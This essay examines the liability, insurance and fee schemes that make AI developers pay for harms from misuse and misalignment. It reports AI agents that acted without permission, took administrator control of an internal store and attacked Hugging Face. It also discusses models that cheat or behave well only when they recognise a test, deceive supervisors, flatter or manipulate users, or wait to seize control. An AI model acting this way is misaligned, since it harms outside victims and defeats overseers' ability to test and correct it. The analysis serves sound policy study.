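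Users report many of the faults they see. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, none of them verified. About 79% describe no damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% describe something irreversible or critical. Overeager agents account for 43% of the complaints and hidden backdoors for 0.4%. Users seldom find something that an agent has hidden, so the low figure for backdoors doesn't show that they are rare.

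Competition can make some faults worse. A model that flatters its users, or nudges them to keep talking, may be more popular than an honest one even though it harms them. Gray Swan tests for both tendencies, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for flattery and 30.7% for manipulative design. Trout mentions that a chatbot may also slowly reinforce the delusions of a user who doesn't realise what is happening.

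### Faults that appear rarely or late

Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in every 10 million tasks. A test of 1,000 runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it. If customers give the model 50 million tasks a day, the fault will appear about five times a day. The developer will soon learn about it from complaints if the consequences are minor, but if a single appearance could black out a country, the first complaint would come too late to prevent the harm.

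Clean test results provide limited reassurance about such faults. If a model completes *n* independent runs without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For a thousand clean runs, that limit is about 0.3%, which may be good enough if the failure is deleting a colleague's file.

Other faults become dangerous only once a model is powerful. A weak model might try to acquire more computing power whenever it could, but if it always failed, customers would see an ordinary product with an occasional odd error. The harm also depends on where the model is used. The July break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Trout and colleagues report that models are becoming more honest and less harmful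 on published tests, but that their abilities are growing faster than their consistency and robustness.

Tests are less informative still if a model can recognise them. Anthropic's alignment researchers warn that a model may behave differently when it realises that it is in an evaluation. If *a* is the share of runs that a model recognises as tests, and it never cheats in those, then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − *a*)

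GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests. A model that cheats in 3.2% of real tasks would get the same score if it recognised three-quarters of its tests and behaved well in those. OpenAI's own safety report found more signs that Astra knew when it was being evaluated, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Those signs don't prove that the model cheats more when nobody is testing it, and customers would eventually notice if it cheated often. But customers' experience provides no such check on a rare and serious fault, and a model that misbehaved only when it was sure the situation was real could pass any number of tests.

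But rare, serious faults may have the same cause as common ones, so a company that fixes the common ones to please its customers may also make a disaster less likely. Faisal reports that Anthropic published evidence for this in August, finding that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Gray Swan also treats cheating on small tasks as a warning, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Customers who pay extra for an honest agent may therefore help protect everyone else. How much they help depends on whether the developer's training teaches the model to be honest or only to avoid cheating where someone is likely to check, and most customers could not tell the difference.

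Trout doubts that companies do enough about the rare faults. He cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer experts said it should have "much" higher priority when the survey's examples of such research included biased decisions, a common and visible fault. The survey is indirect evidence, since it measures researchers' opinions about priorities and not companies' spending. Trout wrote before Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects in November 2026.

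### What the break-in cost OpenAI

The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in are a useful test of whether developers act on harms they bear, because the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems first. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from the company's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
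|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent posting on a message board and using the internet without permission, and took no action to shut it down |
| 27 June | A security alert led researchers to an internal software store that agents were using as a message board; staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Another alert showed that someone had gained administrator-level control of the software store |
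| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the test after partial repairs |
| 10–13 July | About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach |
| 23 July | OpenAI shut down the research models |

On 5 July OpenAI was the only known victim of the intrusion. It bore all the harm, made partial repairs and resumed two days later. It shut the models down only after an outside company had been harmed and the public knew. OpenAI's staff may not have understood in early July how serious the problem was, and one incident can't establish how developers usually behave. But this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company will stop a misaligned model because the model is damaging the company.

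Nguyen and colleagues think that calling the agents "misaligned" or "rogue" helps OpenAI because it draws attention away from managers' decisions. They describe the break-in as an ordinary failure of safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment at length but also covers gaps in security and monitoring. The two explanations can both be true, because a model can pursue aims that nobody intended while its developer carelessly leaves it running.

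The direct cost to OpenAI was small. The company used 3 million hours of computer-chip time to investigate, probably worth about $7 million, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). That is a little more than an hour of OpenAI's revenue. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for much more, including $100 million of computing to build defences against such attacks (*Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, ITPro, 2026).

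The damage to OpenAI's reputation could cost far more than the investigation. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the price. Investors had last valued it at $852 billion, so a 1% fall would have cost its owners $8.5 billion, more than a thousand times the likely cost of the investigation. There is no clear sign that the incident lowered the company's value. OpenAI has since aimed for a higher valuation, though it might have aimed higher still without the break-in.

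OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and added new security rules. By then it was under heavy outside pressure. Reporters had questioned Sam Altman on Capitol Hill in July, and by November the company faced inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. The episode therefore can't show that a developer would fix misalignment without outside pressure.

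A company may also ignore a cost it bears because something else threatens it more. Trout reviews a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can go bankrupt either from an accident or from poor profits. A firm that mainly fears an accident may take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears poor profits takes even less care than its limited assets would predict, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy from poor profits more likely. Studies of real companies find that those with low profit margins tend to have less safe products or more injuries at work, which is consistent with the model. Trout thinks the AI start-ups are more afraid of falling behind than of causing a disaster.

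### How one accident can hurt a whole industry

After the Three Mile Island accident, the American public turned against nuclear power and regulators became stricter with every operator. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Trout expects an AI disaster to do similar damage to developers' shared reputation.

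Shared losses give rivals a reason to care about one another's safety, but each company still has too little reason to invest in its own. Suppose a disaster at one of five equal developers would cut the value of each by $300 billion. The industry would lose $1.5 trillion, but the company deciding how much to spend on prevention would count only its own $300 billion. Neither figure includes the harm to victims. A careless developer can also benefit from the reputation its more careful competitors have earned.

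Nuclear operators reduced this problem by policing one another through the institute they founded after the accident. The institute once helped force out a nuclear plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the government regulator. AI developers have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thought in 2025 that it was very far from ready to play such a role. Developers do show signs of learning from one another's accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found three unrelated cases in which its models had done something similar.

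Concern for reputation can also lead companies to hide a danger. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did, which protected the industry's reputation by keeping safety failures out of public view.

None of this makes misalignment better priced than misuse, because shared reputation gives developers a reason to prevent whichever disaster would frighten people most. If a terrorist used a chatbot to start an epidemic, the public might turn against AI as quickly as if a model had escaped, and perhaps more quickly if many people had died.

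### When the developer gains from the harm

In the cases discussed so far, the developer always loses something in the disaster, even if only a small part of the total, but it could also gain. Trout cites a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that a company with a decisive lead in AI might turn its economic power into political control and create "a world government dictatorship".

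A developer using its own model to seize power doesn't fit the category of misuse or misalignment, because no outsider is misusing the model and the model may be doing exactly what its developer wants. Better alignment could make the seizure easier, since it would depend on obedient systems. An individual insider might also secretly train a model to serve them, which would make it misaligned from the company's point of view but not the insider's.

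The usual incentives are weak here or work in reverse. Insurers don't cover harm that a policyholder causes on purpose. A court can punish the plotters only if they fail, since after a successful coup they would control the courts. If *s* is the chance of success, *G* the gain and *F* the punishment, a selfish plotter will go ahead when

*s* · *G* > (1 − *s*) · *F*

More capable AI raises *s*, which increases the expected gain and makes punishment less likely. Shared danger doesn't deter the plotter either, because the plotter expects to end up safer and richer than everyone else.

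A company has good reason to guard against a plot by one of its employees, because its shareholders and other staff could lose everything, but less reason to guard against a plot by its own leaders. Liability would do even less to deter government officials from using AI to seize power. Weil points out that the law shields many governments from being sued, and that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones.

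### Comparing the two at different scales

When the developer loses from a disaster, what it loses depends on the cause and size of the harm. The extinction rows below assume that nobody survives.

| Scale and cause | Liability | Insurance | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: misuse | Weak, because the attacker's crime and other sources of help make claims hard to win | Some cover, but attackers adapt, so premiums are a poor guide to care | Usually little |
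| Ordinary: misalignment | Stronger, especially for physical damage | Cover for agents' mistakes is growing | Usually little, though the developer's own systems may suffer |
| Bankrupting: misuse | Cannot exceed the company's value, and victims often lose | Virtually no private cover | Substantial in an epidemic, otherwise often small |
| Bankrupting: misalignment | Cannot exceed the company's value, but victims win more often | Virtually no private cover | Depends on whether the damage reaches the developer's own country |
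| Extinction: misuse | None | None | Total for each person at the company, but a minute share of the harm |
| Extinction: misalignment | None | None | The same |

When the harm is ordinary in scale, developers usually bear more of the cost of misalignment than of misuse, and customers' dissatisfaction with misaligned products widens the gap. The reverse is true when the misuse is outsiders hijacking a customer's agent, which customers will complain about, and the misalignment is an agent copying a stranger's files during a test, which may leave the victim with no legal claim. It can also be true of larger disasters, if misuse would cause an epidemic that endangers the developer's leaders while a misaligned agent would do its damage far away from them.

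Misuse is also easier to price because people can look for weak safeguards without relying on the model to reveal them. Since September 2024, contestants in Gray Swan's public competitions have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models, with more than $1 million in prizes for those who got past the safeguards. The developer and its critics can then argue about a known weakness before anyone uses it to do harm. A fault that appears only when a model detects no sign of being watched is much harder to find this way.

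The best models' safeguards against misuse are also better than the four-step argument would predict. Single attempts to get help from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates aren't comparable with the cheating rates, because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt were independent, 24 attempts would give an attacker an even chance of getting past Astra's biological safeguards. But Astra both cheated less than Neon and resisted misuse better, so OpenAI has not neglected misuse while working on cheating.

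Misalignment may even be the worse priced of the two overall, depending on how its expected harm is divided between small and large disasters. Take the invented figures from the discussion of tort law, 60% of any affordable harm after an escape and 20% after misuse. Suppose all the expected harm from misuse is of that affordable kind, but a share *t* of the expected harm from misalignment comes from human extinction, for which the developer would pay essentially nothing. On average it then pays for

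60% × (1 − *t*)

of the harm from misalignment. If *t* is more than two-thirds, that comes to less than 20%. Someone who thinks that misalignment is dangerous mainly because it could kill everyone should therefore expect developers to underprice it more than misuse.

Even a clear difference in incentives doesn't reveal which risk is larger, because some dangers are harder to reduce than others. Let *c* be the cost of halving a risk and *φ* the share of the harm that the developer bears. If each further halving costs the same, the developer stops spending when the remaining expected harm is

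*c* / (0.69 · *φ*)

Suppose misuse and misalignment each initially have a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $50 billion each. Halving the risk of misuse costs $1.4 billion, and the developer bears 20% of the harm from misuse. Halving the risk of misalignment costs $8.3 billion, and the developer bears 60% of the harm from misalignment.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
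| Share of harm the developer bears | 20% | 60% |
| Spending on care | $3.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Expected harm that remains | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Harm that one more dollar of care would prevent | $5 | $1.67 |

In this example, the developer has three times as much incentive to prevent misalignment as it has to prevent misuse, and spends more than three times as much on it, yet misalignment remains twice as dangerous as misuse. The difference in incentives matters for deciding where outside pressure would achieve most, since an extra dollar spent on preventing misuse does three times as much good as one spent on preventing misalignment.

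## Ways to charge developers for harms too large to pay for afterwards

A government that wanted developers to take more care could not rely on ordinary lawsuits alone. After a $10 trillion disaster, a court could take everything a trillion-dollar company owned and still leave nine-tenths of the harm unpaid, and after human extinction no court would exist to award damages. Lawyers and economists have therefore proposed charging developers earlier, for smaller incidents or for the risk itself, or making their rivals and investors pay as well.

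| Proposal | Who pays | When | What sets the amount | Misuse or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for near misses | The developer or its insurer | After a small harm that could have been much worse | A jury's estimate, after hearing experts | Both in principle, but mainly misalignment |
| Foom liability | The AI system's owner or its insurer | After a small harm | A formula fixed by law | Misalignment |
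| Public indemnity | Each developer of a large model | Before each training run | A survey of experts | Both |
| Shared residual liability | All the large developers | After a catastrophe that one of them can't pay for | A court's award, divided by a formula | Both, if a court finds a developer liable |
| Catastrophe bonds | The developer, and investors if disaster strikes | Every year, and after a disaster | Investors' judgment and a safety index | Both, depending on the contract |

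### Damages for near misses

A near miss is an incident that causes harm a developer can pay for but shows that much larger harm was possible. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes adding punitive damages to ordinary compensation for near misses. Courts normally use punitive damages to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would base them on the disaster that might have happened, so that the developer pays in advance for harm that nobody could collect damages for later.

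In Weil's clinical trial example, a misaligned system deceives 100 patients, and each suffers $100,000 of injury. A jury finds that releasing the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

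*S* = *N* · (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) · (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

*S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff. *N* is the expected harm from every catastrophe the developer risked that would be too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. *C*ₚ/*C*ₜ is therefore the plaintiff's share.

*E*ₚ is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a precaution that halves the small harm also halves the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average elasticity for all compensable harms.

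The trillion-dollar firm in the earlier example left a 0.2% risk of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $20 billion. If its model will also cause 20 smaller incidents on average, all equally costly and equally linked to the disaster, the firm would pay 1/20 of that $20 billion, or $1 billion, for each incident.

Now suppose the model deceives its supervisors in half of the incidents and gives bad medical advice in the other half. Precautions against deception do much more to prevent the disaster, so the developer pays four times as much for each incident of deception.

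| Kind of incident | Expected number | Elasticity | Punitive damages for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving supervisors | 10 | 0.8 | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| Bad medical advice | 10 | 0.2 | $0.4 billion | $4 billion |

The total is still $20 billion, because the elasticities only determine how it is divided among incidents. A developer can lower the total by making the disaster less likely. If it halves the risk, *N* falls to $10 billion and every award halves. If it halves the number of small incidents without changing the risk of disaster, it pays twice as much for each remaining incident. On the curve in the earlier example, a firm that expected to pay the whole of *N* would spend about $9 billion on care instead of $4.6 billion.

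This works only if *C*ₜ is the harm the developer should have expected, not the harm that happened. In the clinical trial, an award of $2 billion is correct if an incident of this kind was certain. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would pay only $200 million on average, so the award should be $20 billion. Weil defines *C*ₜ as expected harm but then describes estimating it by counting the harm already done, which would give the smaller award.

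Estimating *N* is harder. Weil suggests testing whether the model could follow each route to catastrophe, and then whether it would. Adding up the expected harm from the routes tested, including misuse, gives a lower bound, because the testers may have missed some. The jury would have to ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model, given what it knew or should have known. The jury should not raise that estimate because the incident showed the model was more dangerous than its makers thought, or lower it because the incident got the model withdrawn and so made disaster less likely.

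The jury would also need a line between harms a developer can pay for and harms it can't. Weil's paper puts this line at $1 trillion, but he told AXRP that he would start much lower, because insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. He would let a developer raise the line by showing that it could insure for more.

Extinction would count towards *N* like any other harm. If all human lives are worth $8,200 trillion, as in the earlier estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction adds $8.2 billion to the bill. A 0.1% chance adds $8.2 trillion, more than any developer is worth. A company could therefore pay near-miss damages in full for a small risk of extinction, but not for a large one.

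Misuse is likely to produce fewer suitable cases than misalignment. If a chatbot helped someone poison ten people, that might show it could have helped kill millions. But police may stop a plot before anyone is hurt, and then nobody has an injury to sue over. Even when people are hurt, they must show that the attack would probably have failed without the model.

### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a simpler version in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control before they notice anything wrong. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk was low and help a lot if it was high. The scenario requires many unusual things to happen together, so he expects many near misses for every full disaster.

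Under his proposal, the owner of the system would owe

*D* = (*M* + *H*) · *F*^*k*

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* and *F* are numbers fixed by law, and *k* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven of them concern the system: it was improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deceiving people intentionally, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control, or stealing. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

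Hanson did not set values for *M* and *F*. Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3. The clinical trial did $10 million of harm and involved an agent that deceived people, so *k* is at least 2. If *k* is 2, the owner owes $99 million. If the court also finds that the owner monitored the system negligently, the owner owes $297 million. If all eight conditions had applied, the owner would have owed $72 billion.

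Weil thinks the formula is harder to apply than it looks, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. He also sees no good reason to weight them equally. The example supports him, since one borderline finding triples the bill. But an advantage of Hanson's formula over Weil's is that nobody has to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. Weil says he would accept a fixed formula if someone could design one that tracked the risk well and was easy to apply.

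Hanson would also make owners insure against these damages. *Foom Liability*, a reply with the same title, suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories to have insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages, and prefers this to a pause in research. The reply says Hanson's idea at first seemed to amount to a near-total ban. The idea might still have that effect, because insurers offer so little cover for AI.

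Weil wants compulsory insurance too, partly because some developers' leaders don't believe in the danger and so won't fear the damages. An insurer would probably be more cautious. Damages for near misses could suit insurers better than catastrophes do, since they replace one enormous loss with several of perhaps $1 billion each. But these damages would be punitive, and some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule as well.

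### Objections to near-miss damages

American courts generally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Either is hard to prove against a developer that believed its model was safe. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that awards of much more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1.

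Weil does not expect courts to make these changes. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for cases where a wrongdoer escapes paying, but courts have not adopted their view. A state legislature could instead drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem, because part of the Supreme Court's concern is that defendants should have fair warning of what they might owe.

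Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects on more practical grounds that courts' estimates of the risk would vary widely and leave out much of what experts know. A developer might then decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety research.

Weil answers that the estimates only need to be right on average. A developer that is equally likely to owe nothing or $2 billion expects to pay $1 billion, the same as if it were certain to owe that amount. But the errors may not cancel out. Judges can cut a punitive award they consider excessive but don't normally raise one that is too low, and a developer's lawyers would push the average down further. Weil also answers that regulators have to estimate the danger too, and before they have seen how a model fails. That is true, but a regulator can decide whether to require a test with a much rougher estimate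 than a court needs to decide whether a company owes $1 billion.

Near-miss damages could also encourage developers to suppress warning signs. Weil worries that a developer could train its model to avoid every small incident and owe nothing, even if the model was just as likely to cause a disaster. A developer might also avoid testing for dangers, because a worrying result could increase *N*. The formula partly deals with this by including what the developer should have known.

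Ramakrishnan lists penalties that legislatures could add. A developer that harmed someone would pay extra damages if it had failed to find and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired investigators would be personally liable, even though bankruptcy normally protects them. Directors could also be liable if their company had skipped a precaution that a comparable company had used. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these penalties would fully remove the incentive to avoid finding out.

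The hardest cases for Weil's scheme are catastrophes that give no warning. The award for each warning incident is *N* divided by the expected number of such incidents, so it grows as they become rarer.

| Expected number of near misses | Award for each, if *N* is $20 billion |
|---|---|
| 20 | $1 billion |
| 1 | $20 billion |
| 0.1 | $200 billion |
| 0.01 | $2 trillion |

In the last row, the award exceeds what the trillion-dollar firm could pay, so the firm is judgment-proof again. Awards in the third row could also be dangerous. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection", which here could mean racing ahead with a risky model because its owners have little left to lose.

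Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely, but he doubts they are. A misaligned system might aim only to finish its current task, and so have no reason to avoid getting caught afterwards. Another might try to take control too early and fail. A system that waited until it was sure of winning would produce no near miss, and Weil says other policies would have to deal with that danger.

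The July break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for Weil's view, since OpenAI's models misbehaved openly and did limited damage. It also exposes a gap in his formula, which sets punitive damages as a multiple of the victim's ordinary compensation. If a model only copied a company's files, the company may not be entitled to compensation, and the punitive damages would then be zero, however alarming the incident was.

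### A compulsory fee before training

Trout proposes that anyone using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model pay the government a fee in advance, and that the government cover the damage from a disaster. A companion paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues for compulsory insurance partly because of the winner's curse, meaning that the developers who most underestimate a risk are the most likely to take it. A fee replaces an uncertain cost, which overconfident developers might ignore, with a definite one.

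The fee would equal the expected harm. A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and experts would be surveyed regularly on how likely each one was. If the experts put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.2%, the developer would pay $20 billion before starting to train. If it could convince them that new safeguards would halve the risk, it would save $10 billion.

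Trout prefers a survey because developers know more than an agency would. Their staff could also answer it, and could say how dangerous they thought a model was without revealing how it worked. But it is difficult to get candid answers about a disaster that has not happened, because nobody can check them.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, is a way to reward candid answers without checking them. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer then earns a score of

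log₂(share of people who gave it / share that people predicted would give it)

so it pays to give an answer that turns out to be more common than people expected. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether a planned model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If 30% answer yes, but the experts had predicted that only 15% would, each expert who answered yes scores log₂(30/15) = 1 and each who answered no scores log₂(70/85) ≈ −0.28.

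Experts can expect honest answers to score well because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen a worrying test result will guess that some colleagues have seen similar results. Experts who have seen nothing worrying will predict fewer yes answers. The worried expert therefore expects yes to be more common than the whole group predicts, and expects to score well by answering yes. Someone who isn't worried can reason the same way about answering no. The argument holds only if each person believes most of the others are answering honestly.

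A developer would have a strong reason to lie in its answers, because lowering the estimated chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points would save it $1 billion. Trout suggests either paying far more for good answers or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Each developer could still exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models, so he wants most respondents to be independent experts. He would also fine collusion, reward people who report it, and forbid developers from polling the experts just before the survey. Finding enough experts without ties to the large developers could be difficult.

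The method rewards people for saying what they believe, but their beliefs may be wrong, and they vary widely. In a 2023 survey cited by Friedman, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of the experts put it at 25% or more. Those figures are for AI as a whole, and estimates for a single model could vary even more.

The survey questions also affect what the fee encourages. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on the answer would encourage developers to train smaller models but would not reward them for making a large one safer. To encourage care, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions, and the experts would have to know what those precautions were.

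#### Matching developers' spending on research

Trout would use some of the fees to pay for safety research, which every developer would like its rivals to fund. He proposes quadratic funding, in which developers contribute to the projects they find useful and the government adds money until each project's total is

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where the *c*'s are the contributions. If five developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the project receives $5 million and the government adds nothing.

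This encourages each developer to consider how research benefits the others. When five developers contribute equally, an extra dollar from one raises the total by $5. Each therefore keeps contributing until another dollar of research would benefit it by only 20 cents, since $5 of research then returns just the dollar it put in. At that point the five together gain exactly a dollar from the last dollar of research, so the total is efficient for them as a group. The fee accounts for the public's benefit, because research that makes models safer lowers what every developer owes.

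The system is easy to cheat. A developer that split its $5 million between five companies posing as independent contributors would collect $20 million from the government. Trout says the programme would need defences against fraud, and that both the survey method and quadratic funding need more testing.

#### Why the fee for extinction is a tax

For disasters that people survive, Trout's scheme is a form of insurance. The developer pays a premium and the government compensates the victims. After human extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation, so the part of the fee charged for extinction risk gives the developer no cover. That part is in effect a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others.

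The tax would still give the developer a reason to be careful, because lowering the risk would lower the tax. It would also work for catastrophes that give no warning, and for models that escape during internal testing, since the developer would pay before training begins. However, the amount depends heavily on the estimated risk. The largest developers could afford $8.2 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but the tax for a one-in-a-thousand chance would amount to a ban.

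Weil favors such taxes for climate change but not for AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but one model may be much more dangerous than another of the same size, and he thinks nobody can yet measure the difference in advance. He adds that a government that could measure it could simply decide which models to allow. Trout's survey is meant to provide this measurement. It is unclear whether the survey would be more accurate than a jury's estimate, because it would draw on more experts but the jury would have seen how the model failed.

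By 2026, Trout and colleagues were recommending an arrangement closer to the Price-Anderson Act, in which private companies bear the first losses and the government covers the rest. In return, the government could demand security measures, openness and contributions from the industry. Weil had already argued against copying that Act. He thinks it suits a technology that regulators know how to make safe, and that AI developers should bear the risk of the worst losses themselves. His objection would be weaker if developers of more dangerous models had to contribute more.

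### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability", under which the other large AI companies pay whatever the responsible company can't. The proposal is based on American state guaranty associations, which make solvent insurers cover the claims of a failed one.

Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and one causes a $3 trillion disaster. Under ordinary liability, it pays $1 trillion and the victims bear the other $2 trillion. Under Friedman's scheme, the other four developers cover that $2 trillion by paying $500 billion each. The scheme would collect nothing after an extinction, and even after a $10 trillion disaster the five companies together could pay at most half, and probably less, because a disaster that large would reduce the value of the whole industry.

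The companies would have a reason to watch one another. Suppose the developer has a 0.2% chance of causing the $3 trillion disaster, and could halve that chance by spending $1.5 billion on a precaution. It would save only $1 billion in expected losses, so it would not pay for the precaution alone. But each of its four rivals would save $500 million. They would gain by together paying half the cost, or by refusing to do business with the developer until it took the precaution.

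Friedman suggests several forms this pressure could take. The companies could share safety tools, agree on common standards and hire outside auditors. They could also set up a jointly owned insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done, and give cheaper cover to members that take extra precautions.

Each company would still prefer the others to do the work. An inspection that cost $600 million and prevented the $2 billion of expected losses would be worth it for the four rivals together, but not for one acting alone. Nuclear operators reduced this problem by paying for a joint institute. AI companies might find it harder to cooperate, because an inspector from a rival could learn their most valuable secrets.

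If the companies did cooperate on safety, they might also agree to raise prices or keep out newcomers. Friedman would consider exempting their safety agreements from competition law, but a court could struggle to tell which agreements qualify. For example, an agreement to delay new models makes the industry safer but also protects sales of the old ones.

The scheme also gives developers a reason to help each other avoid liability. Rivals pay only if a court finds the responsible company liable, so they gain if the victims lose their case or damaging evidence stays secret. This is a particular problem in misuse cases, where victims' claims are already weak.

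A company may take less care if its rivals must pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has used up its own money, so that its owners would lose as much as they do now. Friedman would allow exceptions for companies worth saving, but suggests treating the rivals' payments in those cases as loans.

The formula for dividing the bill is a weaker part of the proposal. Friedman would base each company's share on its riskiness, but suggests measuring that by computing power, model size and AI revenue. All three mainly reflect how big the company is, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size unless the formula also counted their precautions.

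### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that AI developers use them too. Investors would put money into a company set up to hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high rate of interest, called a coupon. If a disaster met the bond's terms, the money would go towards the damages and the investors would lose it.

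The contract has to define the disaster, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

| Trigger for payment | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast | The event may not be a real catastrophe |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | No dispute over which company was to blame | Careful developers share the cost of others' failures |

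The article suggests combining them, so that a measurable event would set the money aside and a court's ruling would release it.

The coupon would depend partly on a safety index. Independent assessors would score each developer's precautions, and developers with better scores would pay less. The article assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a further four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. The coupon would therefore be 10% to 14% a year.

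On that basis, five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. With more buyers, or a law requiring developers to issue the bonds, the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within several years. Even $5 billion would pay for only 0.05% of a $10 trillion disaster.

The effect on care would also be small at first. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year by moving from the highest coupon to the lowest, which is less than an hour of OpenAI's revenue. The bonds could still be a useful source of information, because developers would have to publish safety data and investors would lose money if they misjudged the risk. According to the article, if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers had assumed.

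Investors might demand even higher coupons than the article expects. Hurricanes rarely coincide with a fall in the stock market, but an AI disaster could cause one, so investors would lose money on the bonds just when their other investments had fallen. The bonds' price would also not reflect the risk of extinction, for the same reason that share prices don't.

### Liability or safety rules

All these proposals give developers a financial reason to take precautions but let them choose which ones. A regulator could instead require specific precautions. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or the government know more about the danger, whether the companies could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

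These considerations conflict for AI. Developers know much more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But they couldn't pay for the largest harms and might not be sued for many others, which favours regulation. The cost of administering liability or regulation is probably the least important consideration, because the sums at stake are large and few companies build the most powerful models. In another 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell found that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally best.

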